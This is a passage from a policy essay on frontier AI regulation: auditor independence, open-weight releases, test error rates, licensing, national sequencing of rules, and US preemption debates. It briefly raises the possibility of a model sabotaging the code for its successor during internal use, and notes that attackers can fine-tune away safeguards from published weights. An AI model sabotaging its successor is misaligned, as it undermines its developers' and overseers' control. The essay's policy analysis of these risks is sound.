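*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested the effect of a similar conflict of interest. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited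 then polluted less.

This is good evidence for having the state assign evaluators, as AB 1 would. It is weaker evidence that repeat checks would work for AI. Inspectors can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the numbers, but two competent evaluators may disagree about what a test of sabotage measures. A bill published by the New York State Senate takes the opposite approach to AB 1, defining a third-party verifier as someone the developer engages to check compliance with the developer's own framework. The Federation of American Scientists wants to use accreditation and independent funding so that auditors' income doesn't depend on the developer's approval.

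### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument for acting before release is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can add a safeguard or switch the model off. Once it has published the weights, other people can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and a Commerce Department order could not recall their copies.

The FRONTIER Act only partly accounts for this. It treats publishing weights as a "substantial modification", so the developer would have to publish a new report no later than the release, but wouldn't have to wait for anyone to read it. A stronger rule could require the developer to test a fine-tuned version without safeguards, since attackers can make one, and to offer the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights.

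Opponents of such rules point out that public weights let independent researchers examine a model without the developer's permission and let small businesses run it without depending on a large one. Delaying a release also protects hardly anybody if anyone can already download a model that is equally good at hacking. Chinese developers that publish their weights could keep doing so while American companies waited.

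These are good reasons to compare a model with what is already available and to leave most releases alone. They are less persuasive for a model that is clearly more dangerous than any public one, because a company can't take back weights once it has published them. Waiting a few months also delays access for researchers and defenders, but the company can still publish the weights later.

Supporters also argue that a model could do lasting damage during internal use, before any customer sees it, by sabotaging the code for its successor. The evidence for this danger is much weaker than the evidence that published weights can't be recalled, so the argument supports assessments before internal use better than it supports a long ban.

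### Immature tests and unskilled auditors

Critics reply that tests are not good enough to carry these consequences. Suppose one frontier model in 20 is truly dangerous, and an audit flags 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is

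40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 0.30

Seven out of ten shutdowns would therefore stop a safe model. This is a serious objection to permanently withdrawing a model, or refusing a licence, based on one audit, but a weaker objection to a short pause. If a second, fully independent test of the same accuracy also flagged the model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to about 77 percent. Real tests would be less independent, because two evaluators may share mistaken methods, but a second test would usually still help.

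The objection also has little force against an audit of whether a company kept its promises. Even without a science of AI danger, an auditor can find out whether the company ran the tests in its framework, or whether 40 people had access to the weights when the company had said ten.

Finding enough competent auditors may be harder than writing the standards. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about auditing and its pitfalls. Many people who could do the job work for developers or might hope to. An evaluator who spends years inside one company may also come to see its risks as its staff do.

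Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or whose methods had become obsolete. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. But the bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so a verifier that was merely careless would not have to compensate the victims.

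Without the immunity, a small auditing firm could be liable for a billion-dollar disaster that it could not pay for and that probably no insurer would cover. If every mistake could bankrupt a verifier, few firms would apply for licences, or those that did would call every model unsafe to protect themselves. A cap on damages would avoid this problem while keeping some of the incentive to be careful.

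### Incumbents and foreign competitors

These rules might also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI or Google can hire another hundred compliance staff more easily than a start-up can hire ten. Licensing poses the greatest risk of this, because a newcomer can't sell anything without official approval, and existing companies can lobby for standards that suit their own methods.

Mowshowitz replies that the California bills put meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories and would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is largely right for SB 27, which would slow the leaders, but less convincing for AB 1, because a company that spends $101 million a year would have the same evaluators in its offices as one that spends $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point because it requires a licensed verifier only for companies with at least $10 billion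 in AI spending over three years.

The most difficult objection is that California's laws can't slow foreign competitors. In the example, a six-week pause would turn a three-week lead over the Chinese company into a three-week deficit. If that company has weaker safeguards, the pause might make the world more dangerous, because the company would then have the most capable model.

But this objection assumes the lead is worth having. If the model is weakening the company's security, using it to build the next model may damage that lead and make it easier for the competitor to steal the weights. Minimum security standards would protect a company against theft without making it stop work. A narrow order would also disrupt the company's work less than a complete shutdown, since the engineers could go back to the previous model for AI research while the auditor ran the tests.

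Some industry leaders want governments to set the limits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, saying that governments will need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. A company that has to stop alone loses ground to all its competitors. If the same rule stops every American developer at the same point, each loses ground only to companies abroad, a smaller but still real loss when the nearest of them is three weeks behind.

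## The order in which countries adopt these measures

A parliament can give officials the power to stop dangerous models in a single vote, but they can't use that power well until they have evidence about the models and staff who can judge the evidence. Several other measures also depend on something the government has to build first. Countries have nevertheless adopted the measures in very different orders. The United States began with reporting duties, Britain with tests, the EU with a law, and China with a filing that companies must complete before launch.

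### What each measure needs first

| Measure | What it needs first | Useful without the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Skilled evaluators and a willing developer | Yes |
| Chip controls | Export law and enforcement staff | Yes, but they reveal little about the models |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | A definition of who must publish | Yes |
| Duty to report incidents | Definitions of the developer and the incident, and an office to read the reports | Mostly |
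| Compulsory access | A statute, a definition of who is covered, and evaluators | No |
| Audit | Something to audit against, and competent auditors | No |
| Power to stop a model | Evidence from tests or reports, staff to judge it, and a way to appeal | No |
| Licence | The same as a power to stop, but for every covered model | No |

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, although it has no testing institute. Audits, however, require a standard to check against. Illinois requires both audits and a published framework, so auditors can at least check whether a company keeps its own promises.

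Standards can take longer to write than the law that relies on them. The EU AI Act has strict rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies fell behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules until the standards and other guidance were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for uses like recruitment.

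A government can save time by starting on the slow parts early. Suppose a country needs 12 months to pass an audit law, 18 months to write the standards, six to approve the auditors and three for the first audits. If it takes these steps one at a time, it gets its first results after

12 + 18 + 6 + 3 = 39 months

If experts start on the standards while parliament debates the law, the wait falls to

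18 + 6 + 3 = 27 months

The country gains a year without passing the law any sooner.

Staffing is also slow. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) expected a new regulatory body to take several years to set up. It also compared Britain's spending on different kinds of expertise: £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI, and £400 million for AISI by the end of the decade. Britain was therefore spending much more on people who could find problems than on people who could make companies fix them. The paper opposed turning AISI into the regulator, because developers might then trust it less.

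### Reversals in the United States

President Biden's 2023 order made developers report large training runs, and the US institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* notes that the revocation fulfilled a Republican campaign pledge that had blamed the order for stifling innovation.

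The reporting duties lasted less than 15 months, but the testing agreements survived. A president can quickly revoke a predecessor's executive order, so a duty that the next administration is likely to oppose needs to be written into statute. A voluntary agreement is more likely to last because both sides benefit from it.

The new administration then focused on encouraging AI development and discouraging state regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the June 2026 order on voluntary cyber testing a "marked change" from this approach. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had declined to sign a very similar version because he was concerned about innovation.

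The US government has been much more willing to impose requirements on chip exporters than on AI developers. An exporter generally needs a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, for instance, but a developer in California doesn't have to tell the federal government that it is training a frontier model. This is partly because the Commerce Department already had export laws it could use, while general duties on American developers would need a new Act of Congress or another unusual use of emergency industrial powers. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but the general duties on frontier developers still came from the states.

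### The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's leaders as Clayton along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

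The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to Stan, Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the September accord with AI companies.

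The task force is supposed to recommend what the federal government should do about AI. This reportedly includes how companies report incidents and how Washington responds (Wasinger and Yang, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, 2026). The task force is also meant to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so a recommendation on incident reporting seems more likely than one for licences or compulsory tests.

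Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects industry self-regulation to come first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he predicts that Clayton will encourage the six companies that signed the accord to set up a self-regulatory organisation. The task force would offer it voluntary guidance and then consider whether it needed executive or legislative "backstops". Nguyen also wants the organisation to include members such as hospitals and banks that use frontier models, and public-interest groups that could appeal to a government overseer if the companies ignored them.

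Clayton's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and which he supervised as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But in that case the law came first. Congress provided for such associations by law in 1938, and the authority's predecessor registered the next year. Most brokers who deal with the public now have to join, and the commission must approve most new rules. An AI company could leave a voluntary body whose rules it disliked, so the backstop may have to come first.

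### Preemption and the gap it could leave

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has the power to preempt state laws on AI development. The dispute is mostly about whether it should do so before federal duties are ready to replace those laws.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with almost no federal rules to replace them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December Trump issued an executive order giving the Commerce Secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information (Federal Register, 2025). Critics could make that argument against California's requirement that developers publish their frameworks.

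The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since then. It argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone. An agency's rules can displace state law, but only if Congress has given the agency enough authority.

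In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected to "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. That would make them harder for a later president to cancel.

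Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more open to a trade but thought this one was poor, telling Roll Call that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts."

Timing could make the trade worse than it looks. Suppose Congress passed such a law on 1 July 2027, preemption began that day, and the detailed federal rules took 18 months to write. States would be barred from acting immediately and until July 2030, but the full federal system would not exist until January 2029. Developers could still face the basic duties in the meantime, but California would almost certainly be unable to pass SB 27's limits on self-improving AI, even if a serious incident occurred during those 18 months.

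Congress could avoid this by displacing each state duty only when an equivalent federal one took effect. California's law already allows such a switch for incident reports. Developers would have to comply with several state laws for longer, but the three main ones are nearly identical.

Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, rather than the states, should take the lead because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but a weaker reason to remove state laws before Congress has agreed on one.

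The White House still prefers cooperating with companies to regulating them, and the vice president praised this approach when the accord was signed in September (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In March 2026, it had recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, contains a much fuller set of federal duties, but any negotiations over state laws will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January.

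Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that President Trump wants light regulation and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats may have to accept preemption of state laws to get his signature.

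### Five other sequences

| Place | First step | Later steps | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing institute, November 2023 | Promise of legislation, July 2024; cybersecurity amendment, October 2026 | No general law on frontier models |
| EU | Proposed law, April 2021 | In force, August 2024; duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Enforcement since August 2026 |
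| China | Filing of recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Assessment of generative AI before launch, August 2023 | Filing continues; no general AI law |
| Japan | Safety institute, February 2024 | AI promotion act, May 2025 | Few duties and no fines |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act passed, December 2024 | In force, January 2026 | Little enforcement during the first year |

#### Britain

The British government planned a fairly narrow law when it promised legislation in July 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's paper cited reports that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an independent public body. The paper suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, after the American election but before the EU finished its code of practice, so that Britain could influence the code.

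That opportunity passed. In 2025 ministers began planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, but had not introduced it when Kanishka Narayan became AI minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain already effectively bans superintelligence because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model there illegal.

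John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, says this overstates the law. A developer can train on licensed material, and one that doesn't is more likely to face a lawsuit from the owners than a criminal charge. Narayan's argument also doesn't apply to models that companies train in America and sell in Britain, which are most of the models AISI tests.

Others in government want to go further. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. A few days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected making such testing a legal duty.

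#### The European Union

The EU passed its law first but gave companies and officials time to prepare. Even so, the code of practice came out more than two months late, on 10 July 2025, only 23 days before the duties for general-purpose models began. The Commission could not enforce those duties for another year.

The postponement proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses and did not move these dates. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2026. More time might not have solved the AI Office's staffing problem, since its evaluation unit was still small after two years' notice of the date.

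#### China

China could begin by requiring filings because it already had an internet regulator with provincial offices and long experience of judging online content. It first required them for recommendation algorithms, then for artificial images and voices, and finally for chatbots. Each new rule could use the system built for the last one. This let China control what chatbots say quickly, but it did not give the regulator experts who could test whether a model can hack into a power company.

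China's 2017 national AI plan set out a slower schedule for the law as a whole: ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, initial laws and the ability to assess AI security by 2025, and a more complete legal system by 2030. China has many binding rules on AI but has not yet combined them in one general law.

#### Japan and India

Japan's 2025 act mainly promotes AI. It sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister, requires a national plan and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and give advice, but the act has no fines. An official who learned of a dangerous model would therefore have to persuade the developer to act or use powers under another law.

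India has published one of the clearest sequences. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 begin with new institutions, risk frameworks suited to India and voluntary commitments, followed by common standards, amendments to existing laws and an incident reporting system. New laws for emerging risks come last.

### Test first, then legislate

The case for testing first is that legislators don't yet know what to require. In a paper, the Tony Blair Institute urged the government to "prioritise getting the details right" and warned that a rushed bill could damage AISI's working relationship with developers. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, although the institute says they did not necessarily endorse all of it. These contributors had an interest in avoiding strict rules, but they also knew how quickly the technology was changing.

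Some of the paper's advice has aged well. It argued that putting a threshold for compute or training cost in an Act of Parliament was premature, because small models might acquire dangerous abilities. A British law based on the thresholds common at the time could now miss a distilled model that is good at hacking. Meanwhile, AISI has found vulnerabilities and developed much harder tests without any new law.

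A government that waits to learn more before legislating can always find something else to learn. In 2024 the main reason to wait was that safety standards were immature. In 2026 Reynolds emphasises that Britain could lose access to the best models. The conclusion is still to wait, even though the main reason has changed, which suggests that better tests alone would not produce a law.

Supporters of waiting can fairly cite October's cybersecurity amendment as proof that Britain acts when the evidence is strong, but the amendment came after AI agents had broken into government systems in several countries. Ministers would have a better case for waiting if they said in advance which test result or incident would make them legislate.

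### Legislate before habits harden

Arnold and Amdur want Congress to take "decisive action now". The philosopher David Collingridge described the general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many companies and customers depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

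American state laws provide some evidence that early choices last. New York and Illinois both ended up with California's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which probably misses most of the 2026 break-ins. But a weak first law does not always prevent a stronger one. California legislators introduced a much stricter bill, AB 1, little more than a year after SB 53 became law.

Early legislation risks regulating the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add a part covering these models while still negotiating the rest of the law. The compute threshold they chose now has the weaknesses described earlier.

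Yet the EU could add those rules fairly quickly because it already had a bill under discussion. It is also the only one of the three Western governments that can now fine a frontier developer for refusing a test. Legislators can limit the damage from early mistakes by writing the basic duties into law and letting officials update the numbers, as the EU does with its threshold, but this works only if officials do update the numbers.

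### Pass powers that wait for a trigger

A government can also pass a law that takes effect only after a specified event. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments of the form "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The paper is mainly about commitments by companies, but a legislature could use the same form for the powers of the state. Companies would face few new burdens unless the danger appeared, and officials could then respond without waiting for a new law.

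South Korea's strictest safety duties apply only to models that meet certain conditions, and the government at first thought no existing model did. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would allow stop orders only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

In early 2025, Parliament could have passed a law with a trigger, giving AISI the right to test unreleased models once any model completed a simulated attack on a whole company network. Claude Mythos Preview did this in April 2026, so AISI would have had a legal claim to new models five months before the White House asked companies to withhold them. American companies might still have obeyed the White House, but they would have had to break British law.

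The result depends heavily on the trigger. A law triggered by a death or $1 billion in damage would not have taken effect after the 2026 break-ins. One triggered by any unauthorised entry into a real computer system would have taken effect that summer, perhaps because of a fairly minor case. If the trigger were a capability test, a developer might avoid giving AISI the model that would pass it.

Critics can also reply that a dormant power will fail when the government needs it. If a trigger gives the government a right to test models but nobody has hired evaluators, the right may be useless for a year or more. The public may also pay less attention once ministers can say that a law already exists. Parliament could address the first problem by funding the staff, requiring incident reports and setting up an appeals process immediately, so that only the most intrusive powers depend on the trigger.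 This would cost money even if the trigger never came, but less than a full licensing system.

### Whether national rules must wait for international ones

Corbett reports that Reynolds doubts domestic legislation can slow the most advanced AI. The international alternative would start with Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to Breese, Andy Burnham has promised to use the presidency to put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code" on its benefits and risks.

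A G20 code would probably be voluntary and take a long time to negotiate. The G20 decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a strict text, and the group can't fine companies. Even if leaders agreed on a code at their summit in late 2027, each country would still have to put it into law. A government that waited for this process might not impose its first duty on developers until 2028 or later.

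The 2026 talks between the United States and China are also a weak reason to wait, because so far they have created ways for the two governments to communicate but no known duties for developers. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported in September that the two countries had agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this.

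The incident channel also depends on national rules. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could warn China only if it knew about the break-in, and no general federal law requires the developer to report it. The reporting system that the Super Intelligence Force is building could help. Nuclear inspections similarly depend on national records. Under the standard agreements, each country keeps an account of its own nuclear material, and international inspectors check that account.

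Countries could also begin with smaller agreements. The Tony Blair Institute's paper proposed that Britain accept safety tests run by other countries that had signed the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. This would save time and limit the number of governments that handled a developer's secrets. But British officials would need to see how the Americans had run a test, and CAISI's pause in publishing shows why a summary might not be enough. Nguyen suggests that an American self-regulatory body should give allied institutes such as AISI a way to comment on its standards.

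The case for waiting for other countries is strongest for limits on how powerful a model can be, because a country that stops its own developers gains little safety if a less careful rival carries on. But joining a shared limit would take much of the same groundwork as imposing one alone, including a register of chips, inspectors who can check a training run, and a law that makes developers let them in. If the United States and China agreed on a limit in 2028, a country that had started this work in 2027 could begin checking its developers much sooner than one that had waited.
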